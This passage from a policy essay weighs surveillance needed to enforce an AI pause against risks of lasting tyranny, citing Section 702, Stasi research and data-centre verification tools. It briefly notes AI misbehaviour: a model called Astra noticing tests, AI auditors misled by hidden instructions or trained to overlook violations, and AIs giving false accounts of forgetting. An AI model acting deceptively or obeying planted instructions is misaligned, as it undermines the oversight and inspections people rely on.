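The best evidence that surveillance has stopped attacks comes from a different programme, known as Section 702 after part of an American law. Under it, the NSA collects the communications of particular foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. In a separate review of this programme, the oversight board, PCLOB, examined more than 50 counterterrorism cases and reported in July 2014 that in about 30 of them the programme had supplied the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009, for instance, the NSA was monitoring the email address of a suspected al-Qaeda member in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask about making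 explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway.

Most of these investigations began with one suspect, as one would expect from the arithmetic. Section 702 surveillance started with people the agency already had reason to watch, though it is broader than an ordinary wiretap because it also collects the messages of many people who write to those targets.

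Peter Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation (2014) examined 225 people charged with jihadist terrorism in the United States after September 2001. The bulk telephone records helped start at most 1.8 per cent of the investigations, and Section 702 surveillance 4.4 per cent. Most of the others began with tips, informants or ordinary police work. The study relied on public records, so it may have missed successes that are still secret.

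### Does it reduce ordinary crime?

Bostrom argues that continuous monitoring might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. American state and local governments spent roughly $270 billion on police, courts and prisons in 2021, a little over $800 a person. A system that cost $140 a person would break even if it cut this spending by about 17 per cent. Many poor countries spend less than $140 a person on all three services, so budget savings could not cover the system's cost there, although people would also benefit from less crime.

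Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) combined four decades of evaluations of surveillance cameras and found that crime fell by only about 13 per cent in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violent crime. A tag on every person would leave far fewer gaps than street cameras, so its effect could be much larger, but nobody has tested one.

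Denmark's DNA database had a stronger effect. In 2005, the country began registering far more of the people whom police charged with crimes. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker and colleagues (2021) found that registration lowered reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent. People on the database knew that the police could now identify them from DNA they left at a crime scene.

### Informers in East Germany

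The most careful evidence on the long-term harm of surveillance concerns the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than 1 per cent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

The Stasi did not place informers at random, so comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones could mislead. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East German districts could not make their own laws, but each district's Stasi office decided how intensively to spy. They used only the differences in surveillance between neighbouring counties that could be predicted from the number of informers elsewhere in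 each district. They then followed people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell, using a survey that ran for two decades after reunification.

On average, 38 people in every 10,000 were active informers. The table shows the estimated effect of adding about 14 more per 10,000, which is one standard deviation.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of about 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
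|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, enough to move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The effect on income is about 5.6 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 9 per cent. Political interest was already lower in heavily watched counties just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. That order fits the economists' explanation that distrust came first and later damaged people's prospects, partly by discouraging education.

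Lichter and colleagues also tested whether the watched counties had already been different before the Stasi existed. Within pairs of neighbouring counties, the number of informers in the 1980s was unrelated to voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s. Accounting for political arrests did not change the results. But across all the counties, those with more informers had slightly higher trust. The relationship reversed only when the economists compared neighbours, perhaps because the Stasi had placed more informers where people trusted each other more. The estimate for trust therefore depends heavily on the border comparison. The later, peer-reviewed version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), reports the same lasting loss of trust.

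They calculate that without the Stasi, the income gap between East and West Germany might have been almost half as large. This is their least secure figure, because it extrapolates to counties with no informers, and every county had some.

Bostrom suggests that monitoring might encourage trust, because people could deal safely with strangers. The East German evidence counts against this, but a visible device that records everybody is different from a friend who secretly reports to a dictatorship. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to damage trust between friends less than informers did, though it could still reduce trust in institutions. They caution that the effects may differ in a democracy.

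### Reading about bombs, and joining protests

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for one after the Snowden disclosures. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. He also asked 415 internet users to rate how sensitive the topics were.

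His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. It measures any sudden drop between the two and any change in direction. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reported that views fell by almost 30 per cent, and by more for the most sensitive topics. Common Dreams (2016) reported a fall of 20 per cent. Either figure would mean that many people stopped reading encyclopaedia articles about matters of public importance.

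Penney's study has only 32 monthly data points, and readership of articles about terrorism jumps whenever there is a war or an attack. A burst of news before June 2013 could make readership in the following months look unusually low. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the study in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the government hired a statistician to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, called the model "deeply flawed", partly because of the way it added the 48 articles together, though he accepted that the general method can be sound. He was a paid witness for the government, but his objection to adding up the articles is serious, since a few very popular pages could dominate the total.

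Page views also cannot show who stopped reading, or whether they found the information elsewhere. The people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to switch to a more private source. A chilling effect may therefore make surveillance worse at finding attackers while it discourages innocent readers.

Surveillance can be much better at preventing protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China using nearly three million government purchasing contracts and news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition software after unrest nearby. To test whether the software worked, they used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on pleasant days and the police cannot control the weather. Good weather increased unrest by less in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

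The study cannot show whether people were less angry or only more afraid. Censorship may also have kept some protests out of the news, and police who bought cameras may have tightened control in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the difficulty of finding rare targets, because a government that wants to discourage protest doesn't have to find one person in a million. Thousands of people may be thinking of joining a crowd, and many will stay at home if they believe that a camera might recognise them. Surveillance that fails at its stated purpose can therefore still discourage protest, which its designers never mentioned as a goal.

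### How a system acquires new purposes

In June 2020 a minister in Singapore promised that the government would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, only to trace contacts. The following January another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already tried to use the data in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

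This didn't require a secret plan. Collecting data is expensive, but reusing it costs almost nothing. An official who refuses to search an existing database for a murderer has to defend that choice to the victim's family, while the search takes only a little privacy from each of many other people. Bostrom himself thinks a society could drift into nearly complete surveillance through a series of convenient uses, such as targeted advertising and preventing child abuse.

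Section 702, the American programme with the best record against terrorism, expanded in the same way. It targets foreigners abroad, but FBI staff may search the collected messages for information about Americans. In 2023 the government released a ruling in which the court that supervises the programme described more than 278,000 improper searches. Staff had searched for information about people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, people arrested at racial-justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI has since tightened its rules, and its reported searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 57,000 in 2023.

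### What AI changes

The Stasi needed about one employee or informer for every 75 people. At that ratio, watching 8 billion people would take more than 100 million watchers. AI removes most of that labor cost. In mid-2025, one of Google's cheapest models cost 10 cents per million input tokens, the small units into which a model divides text. A year's transcript of someone who speaks 16,000 words a day comes to about 8 million tokens, which the model could read for less than a dollar.

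Video takes far more processing. The same model turned each frame into 258 tokens, so watching one frame a second for 16 hours a day would cost about $540 a year. That figure excludes cameras, storage and officers, yet it is nearly four times the $140 Bostrom assumed for the whole system. If the price halved twice, video analysis would cost about $135.

AI has also become very good at recognising people. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to scan more than 3 million faces in the street and made 962 arrests. The software gave ten false alerts, or roughly one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten people it misidentified were Black, which is worrying, although ten cases is a very small sample.

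That false-alarm rate is about 30 times better than Bostrom's ratio requires. But the software compares each face with a list of people the police already want to find, and a would-be attacker with no record isn't on any list. To find one, software has to predict what a stranger will do, and there are very few past attackers to train it on. AI has therefore made following known people much cheaper than discovering unknown ones.

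A government can also track people without putting new devices on them. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched a private company's network of more than 83,000 number-plate cameras, many of them in other states, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety. Towns had mostly bought the cameras to catch car thieves and other local criminals.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon said it had no interest in doing that. Amodei argued that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In the past people had some protection because no agency had enough analysts to read all the records.

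## Could enforcing a pause lead to lasting tyranny?

Citizens can often vote out, sue or overthrow a government that abuses its surveillance powers. Some opponents of an AI pause fear that enforcing one could create a government nobody can remove, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

### From a temporary pause to a police state

Matthew Barnett made the most detailed case in the 2023 online debate about pausing AI. (He is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) He thought a brief pause might do some good. He was worried about an indefinite one, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent. His argument has four steps:

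- Governments are likely to extend a pause on AI, even one they meant to be short.
- Computers and training methods keep improving, so breaking the pause becomes cheaper.
- Advanced AI would make a country so rich that only very strong enforcement could stop every country from building it.
- After a few decades, governments could probably sustain the pause only through a worldwide police state.

For the first step, Barnett cited Germany, whose government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident and then made it part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. With AI, governments would have a further reason to extend a pause. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, because a deceptive one might hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove safety before resuming work, Barnett doubted that they would manage it within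 decades. Unused chips and methods would also build up, making it look more dangerous every year to lift the pause.

There is a real risk that a pause will be extended, but this doesn't always happen. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the first American pause on gain-of-function research both ended, although the government imposed a new suspension in 2025.

For the second step, Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years from now on, the same training will cost about $60,000 after ten years and $4,000 after twenty. An international ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would set developers back by only seven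 to ten years.

This calculation assumes that hardware improves as fast under a ban as without one, which is unlikely if the ban closes the factories. It also assumes that researchers find methods nearly as efficient as the brain. Barnett thought governments could stop research on such methods only by building an unprecedented monitoring apparatus and limiting what people ordinarily consider free speech.

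Barnett compared the third step to tax havens. Governments would collectively gain from a high minimum tax on capital, but tax havens persist because a country that undercuts the others attracts their money. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. Barnett therefore expected a long pause to require something close to a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He called the final step uncertain and did not accuse supporters of wanting a police state. He also feared that the distrust and corruption of such a regime would outlast the pause.

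### Power over the world's chips

Nora Belrose, another participant in the debate, thought governments were unlikely to achieve a worldwide pause. If they did, she argued, the added risk of permanent tyranny would outweigh the gain in safety. She did not estimate either, and relied on Barnett for the details. She mostly argued against pauses that only some countries joined, which she expected to move research to less careful developers.

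A specialist in AI hardware who had advised the American government on chip exports argued that whoever ran a worldwide system of chip controls would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on the chips. The specialist thought creating such a position would be especially dangerous while many democracies were weakening, since a politician might use it to stay in office for good.

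AI chips do countless kinds of work directly, whereas people use large quantities of uranium only for bombs and electricity. This weakens the comparison that supporters of controls often make between the two. The specialist spent months looking for a way to block the dangerous uses of the chips without intruding on the others, and concluded that there probably was none.

This objection applies mainly to rules about what chips may do. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would not affect someone who owns only a few chips. The draft would still concentrate power over large clusters. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, and countries outside the agreement could own or make chips capable of leading to superintelligence only under supervision. Each of the two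 powers would have its own means of checking the other and a reason to expose the other's abuses, but this would give less protection against abuses that suit them both.

### What could make a tyranny permanent?

A worldwide police state might still collapse. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could prevent such a collapse. Totalitarian governments try to control every part of people's lives. According to the chapter's abstract, they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that only wanted to keep power might therefore kill far fewer people, and could be harder to recognise as a catastrophe.

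In extracts from the chapter published on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

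Caplan argues that a regime can last indefinitely if each new generation of rulers is as ruthless as the founders. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he quotes a reader who summarises his explanation of the Soviet collapse as a loss of nerve among Stalin's successors that culminated in Gorbachev.

Outside rivals make it harder for a totalitarian state to raise ruthless successors. To avoid falling dangerously behind freer states, it has to let its future leaders learn from them. Those leaders then see how people live elsewhere and may lose faith in their own system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out these influences without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that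 people could not escape such a government's policies by moving to another country.

Technology could help with succession too. Rulers could monitor all candidates for promotion and reject those who showed signs of doubt. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* on his blog, Bet On It, Caplan also imagined a regime that used genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the ruling party. Such tests would predict an individual's politics poorly today.

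AI may give dictators a better way to make their regimes last. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a ruler who leaves an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, with instructions to keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler dies. Error correction like that used in digital storage would keep those goals from changing. Such a regime would need a completely obedient AI far more capable than today's, so a pause in AI development would delay it.

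Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). If the risk is the same in every century, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. Both figures are guesses, and their agreement is little extra evidence because 80,000 Hours knew Caplan's estimate. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government, but he also said he had never lost sleep over the possibility.

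### Would governments go that far?

An early reply to Barnett was that governments would abandon a pause rather than accept tyranny to preserve it. It is hard to imagine Western voters agreeing to wear Bostrom's freedom tags to stop anyone from training a forbidden model. Barnett answered that, if so, an indefinite pause was unworkable, which was still a reason not to campaign for one. But that is a very different conclusion, because an unworkable pause wastes effort and gives an advantage to whoever breaks it, while tyranny might last forever.

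Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement. But leaders might never face a clear choice between a pause and freedom, because governments could add one modest power at a time, as Singapore's did when it let the police use contact-tracing data. And about a quarter of the world's people live in countries where they cannot vote for their leaders, so those governments would not need their consent. The reply makes a worldwide police state much less likely, but does not rule one out.

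Governments could also set a time limit on a pause. Plan A sets a date for restarting development, and Amodei's proposed waiting period ends automatically unless an agency extends it. Barnett's argument barely applies to such proposals, as long as governments keep to the limits.

The worry about lasting tyranny applies much more strongly to the longest proposals. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the task as preventing superintelligence for decades, which "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt only after alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored AI project. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment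 and the concentration of power first. Nobody can say when the world would meet these conditions, and a government that wanted to keep its emergency powers could always find one that was unmet.

Manheim took a position between a short pause and a total ban. He wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous AI, but would allow specific kinds of system once experts concluded they were safe. This would reduce the pressure to break the rules, because people would gradually get more of the benefits. Inspectors would still have to look for forbidden systems for as long as the restrictions lasted.

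### From data centres to citizens

Some critics called Plan A's register of AI chips an "Orwellian dystopia". In reply, the blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story about a Washington insider infuriated by working with Silicon Valley. Whenever he suggested a regulation he thought obvious, people in the technology industry said that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The blogger could not find the story's source, so it proves nothing by itself, but governments do regulate many industries without becoming dictatorships.

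*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* makes a similar argument on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. Governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, as they did with chemical weapons. One more ban would be a large change for the AI industry but a small one for the state. Nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

These comparisons work well for a pause that inspectors can enforce at data centres and chip factories. The comparison with nuclear treaties weakens over time, because bomb material has not become cheap enough for ordinary people to own. If better methods ever made household computers dangerous, governments that shared Scher and colleagues' objection to monitoring them would have to let the halt fail. That would prevent Barnett's final step, but the halt could then last only as long as dangerous AI needed specialised hardware.

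Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers they propose, such as concentrating AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so some of the powers would not be new. This is only partly reassuring, because American officials have misused surveillance powers before.

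The proposed safeguards are shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Shared control would make it harder for one government to use the inspections against its critics. Transparency would be harder to achieve, because inspectors would handle trade secrets and intelligence about hidden projects, and a government could cite either as a reason for not disclosing an abuse.

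### Tyranny without a pause

Scher and colleagues' main answer is that unrestrained AI development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than enforcing a pause. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would leave courts, parliaments and voters little time to respond.

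AI could also make repression easier. Past dictators depended on soldiers, police and informers, who could refuse orders. 80,000 Hours says foreign rivals, domestic resistance and failed successions ended past regimes, and thinks advanced AI could help a dictator overcome all three. It thinks most, and possibly all, plausible routes to permanent totalitarianism involve advanced AI. A pause could therefore reduce the risk of lasting tyranny as well as increase it.

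How much a pause reduces the risk of tyranny depends on how likely humans are to keep control of the AI. Suppose that if superintelligence stayed under human control, there would be a 10 per cent chance of somebody using it to rule permanently. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, the risk of tyranny is 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1). If the chance of losing control is 90 per cent, the risk of tyranny is only 1 per cent, because in most cases the AI would defeat the would-be dictator too. The argument that a pause prevents tyranny should therefore appeal most to people who expect AI to be fairly easy to control. Scher and colleagues are much less confident of that, so the argument should carry less weight in their case for a halt.

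A pause would also only postpone this danger unless people used the time to decide who may control advanced AI and how others can check them. Meanwhile, governments would keep today's models, which already make surveillance cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Those recommendations fit badly with a treaty under which a few governments supervise all the large clusters.

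### A break-even test

We can compare these risks using four quantities. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe without a pause, and r the fraction of that probability that the pause removes. Let t be the net increase in the probability of lasting tyranny from the pause, and v the share of the future's value that such a tyranny would destroy. If a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, a pause is worthwhile when p × r is greater than t × v, before counting the losses from delay.

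The table gives illustrative figures for a supporter and an opponent. The supporter's p of 20 per cent is the estimate the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023, as Scher and colleagues report. The opponent expects AI to be easy to control and so puts p at 1 per cent. The supporter's t would double the rate of 0.5 per cent a century that Caplan's estimate implies.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
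| Probability of AI catastrophe (p) | 20% | 1% |
| Fraction removed by the pause (r) | 30% | 20% |
| Added probability of tyranny (t) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of future value lost to tyranny (v) | 80% | 100% |
| Expected gain (p × r) | 6% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss (t × v) | 0.4% | 2% |

The supporter finds the pause worthwhile and the opponent finds it harmful, both by a wide margin. If the supporter adopted any one of the opponent's figures for r, t or v, the pause would still look worthwhile. With the opponent's figure for p, the gain would fall to 0.3 per cent and the pause would fail the test. The only single figure that would change the opponent's mind is also p, because a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would raise the gain to 4 per cent. Although the two also disagree about tyranny, their disagreement about how dangerous AI is determines whether each supports the pause.

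That result assumes that t is small, which is reasonable for a short pause that inspectors enforce at data centres. Someone who accepts Barnett's argument would put t much higher for an indefinite pause. If such a pause had a 50 per cent chance of producing a worldwide police state, and one in five such states became permanent, t would be 10 per cent. The supporter's expected loss would then be 8 per cent, more than the gain of 6 per cent. With the supporter's other figures unchanged, the pause stops being worthwhile once t exceeds 7.5 per cent. The risk of tyranny can therefore matter as much as the risk from AI when a pause is open-ended.

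Consistent with this, Barnett agreed that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and that a clearly imminent catastrophe could justify such a state. He rejected the bargain because he thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence from real systems, though not of a catastrophe.

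Belrose objected to a pause because she thought that almost all the danger from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability, and that a pause would make such jumps more likely. If she is right, r could be negative, and the pause would fail the test even with no risk of tyranny.

The value of v depends on whether the tyranny is permanent. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts an enforced dystopia from which humanity cannot recover as an existential catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on this view. If such a world contained enough suffering to be worse than no world, v would be above 100 per cent. But Caplan's estimate covers any regime that lasts a thousand years. If humanity then recovered and survived for a million years, the tyranny would have taken up 0.1 per cent of that time, though about forty generations would have lived under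 it.

The length of a pause also matters, because the first years of safety research probably reduce the risk most, while the danger of tyranny grows as enforcement spreads. Suppose a two-year pause would remove 15 per cent of the supporter's risk and add 0.1 per cent to the chance of tyranny, and a ten-year pause would remove 30 per cent and add 5 per cent. The ten-year pause passes the test, with a gain of 6 per cent and a loss of 4 per cent. But its last eight years add only 3 per cent to the gain and about 3.9 per cent to the loss, so the supporter should prefer the two-year pause.

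## Can the same safety be had with less surveillance?

A ten-year pause looked worse than a two-year one because the danger of tyranny grew the longer enforcement lasted. That danger would be smaller if inspectors learned only what they needed to know, or if somebody could stop them from misusing what they learned. Governments would also have less to enforce if better defences made dangerous technologies less harmful.

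### Answering one question and no others

A trained dog can show airport staff whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of structured transparency, in which a system's designers decide in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and the system then enforces those limits.

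They describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a doorman who only needs to know a customer's age sees everything else on her driving licence. A trusted overseer can solve both problems, but somebody then has to watch the overseer, who knows more than anybody else.

A complete solution has five properties, which the table applies to the inspection of an AI data centre.

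| Property | What it would mean in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The inspectors' equipment processes the owner's data, but no inspector can read it |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the data |
| Input verification | Inspectors can confirm that the data came from the chips they are checking |
| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the equipment ran the agreed test correctly |
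| Flow governance | Neither side can change the test without the other |

Arms inspectors once did something similar with simpler equipment. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Uppsala University (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors needed to know only what left the factories, not how they worked. Data centres are harder to check this way, because a newly trained model leaves as a file that looks like any other network traffic.

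### A tap on the cable

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that checks a data centre by repeating a sample of its work. A full version of such a system could operate like this:

1. The owner places a few hundred chips behind a boundary, so that all their traffic with the outside has to cross a cable fitted with a network tap, a simple device that copies it.
2. The tap converts each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the traffic from the hash or find different traffic that has the same one. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, and the owner keeps the traffic.
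3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, and any alteration would change the hash.
4. Those computers repeat the work that the owner says the chips did, such as answering a customer's question with an approved model, and compare the result with the recorded traffic.
5. The inspectors receive a short answer in an agreed form, such as "compliant". The owner gets a copy of everything that leaves, to be sure it contains nothing more.

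Rival governments would not trust each other's processors, so each would repeat the work on its own computers, and the two results would have to match.

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction p of the jobs break the rules and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 3,000 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who breaks the rules in one job in a thousand, however many jobs the data centre runs. But a thousandth of a data centre with 200,000 chips is 200 chips, and 200 H100s at half speed would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about four months. To catch a violation a tenth of that size with the same confidence, inspectors would need ten times as many checks.

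A repeated job may not match the original exactly even when the owner is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. If one honest job in a thousand failed the test, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms, and an owner who cheated could pass off a real violation as another false alarm. The tap also can't detect unregistered chips, or data that an owner smuggles out by radio or along a power line.

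### How ready were these tools in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, Amodo's pilot covered one rack of Nvidia chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Such a rack usually holds a few dozen chips, while Astra probably trained on more than 100,000. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring and published the results, including failures.

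Some simpler tools already work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts data so that the machine's owner can't read it, can support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. Checks on highly sensitive work would require serious investment in security. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. These partners cooperated willingly, whereas a treaty would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

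The field is also small. In May 2026, just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI without full access to it, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the measures it proposes might take about a year to put in place.

David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concluded in December that the tools for verifying AI workloads were not ready (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026). He thought a treaty signed then would probably begin with a shutdown of data centres, which governments could reverse once they had better tools. AI Frontiers objects that a slowdown need not wait for tools that protect secrets, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's laboratories. That is probably true if both governments want an agreement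 badly enough, but they would have to accept more intrusion in order to start sooner.

Inspectors could limit the intrusion by asking for little at first. War on the Rocks describes an arrangement in which a jointly run secretariat would receive narrow records of how owners used their chips and compare them with lists of chips. It would ask for managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions, only if the evidence pointed to a violation.

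### An inspector that forgets

The AI Futures Project's idea of using AI auditors and wiping their memories afterwards is appealing because human inspectors cannot prove that they have forgotten a trade secret. But outsiders would need proof that the AI had forgotten it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a computer program could keep hidden copies of what it learned unless technology prevents this. It proposes running the AI inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that deletes the sensitive information after use. This requires a trustworthy processor, and rival governments distrust each other's hardware.

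Ordinary users are also suspicious of what an AI says about itself. In a study of AI memory, *What should AI forget?* (2026), participants looked through memory settings, asked the AI what it knew, and later checked whether it still remembered things it had supposedly forgotten. One did not believe the AI when it said it had forgotten. These checks were sensible, because an AI can give a plausible but false account of how it works.

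Erasing an AI inspector's memory does not stop it from making bad judgements. The country that trained it could have taught it to overlook that country's violations, and the owner of a data centre could hide instructions to it in the files it reads. Lawfare argues that all parties can examine a program down to the last byte and prove it correct, which is impossible with a human inspector. The argument is good when applied to short, conventional programs, but it does not yet apply to a large AI model, because researchers can read every number in the model and still be unable to predict what it will do. Astra often noticed when somebody was testing it, so a good performance in trials may prove little.

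Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets. Each conveys up to one bit, so an inspector that answered a million questions could reveal about 125 kilobytes, enough to describe a valuable training method. The two sides would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

Trask and colleagues warn that a system can protect data perfectly and still serve a bad purpose. A government could use an AI to watch every street camera, report only the names of people who attended a protest, and erase everything else. This would be oppressive even though the system revealed nothing more than those names. Citizens therefore need some control over who decides what these systems look for.

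### Who watches the watchers?

The usual safeguard is a warrant, which requires police to convince a judge that they have good reason to watch a particular person or place. Warrants work well when there is a suspect but badly in a search for unknown attackers, because police have nobody to name. Judges have sometimes responded by approving programmes that cover everyone.

That happened in the United States, where Congress created a special court for foreign intelligence in 1978 after Senate investigators had exposed decades of illegal spying on Americans. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 33,900 requests, although its judges had some others changed before approving them. In 2006 it began approving the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records.

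The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to suspect. In January 2009, officials admitted that an automatic alert list had broken this rule from the start. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list, only 1,935 met the court's standard. The judges restricted the programme for several months, but they had learned of the violation only because the government reported it. In August 2013, after Snowden had revealed the programme, they wrote their first full explanation of why it was legal. In May 2015, an ordinary appeals court, which heard both sides, ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

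An expiry date did more to end the programme. The law the NSA relied on would lapse on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it, so opponents only had to deny its supporters a majority for renewal, rather than win a majority for repeal. By then they could cite the appeals court's ruling and the oversight board's finding that the records had achieved very little. The law lapsed, and the next day Congress replaced it with one that ended bulk collection, allowed outside lawyers to argue before the secret court, and required the government to publish the court's important rulings.

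This is a success, but Congress had already renewed the same law more than once while the public knew nothing of the programme. The expiry date became useful only after a leak. A pause with an expiry date would need published audits from the start, so that legislators know what they are renewing.

Dividing authority can also help. Suppose five people each hold part of a key, and any three can together switch on a surveillance system. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. If one politician can replace all five, they are not independent, and the chance may be close to 10 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that had reviewed the telephone programme, leaving it too small to open new investigations.

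### Letting citizens look back

The science-fiction writer David Brin thought that people would never stop powerful institutions from watching them, and should insist on watching back. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second, and his principle is now known as reciprocal transparency.

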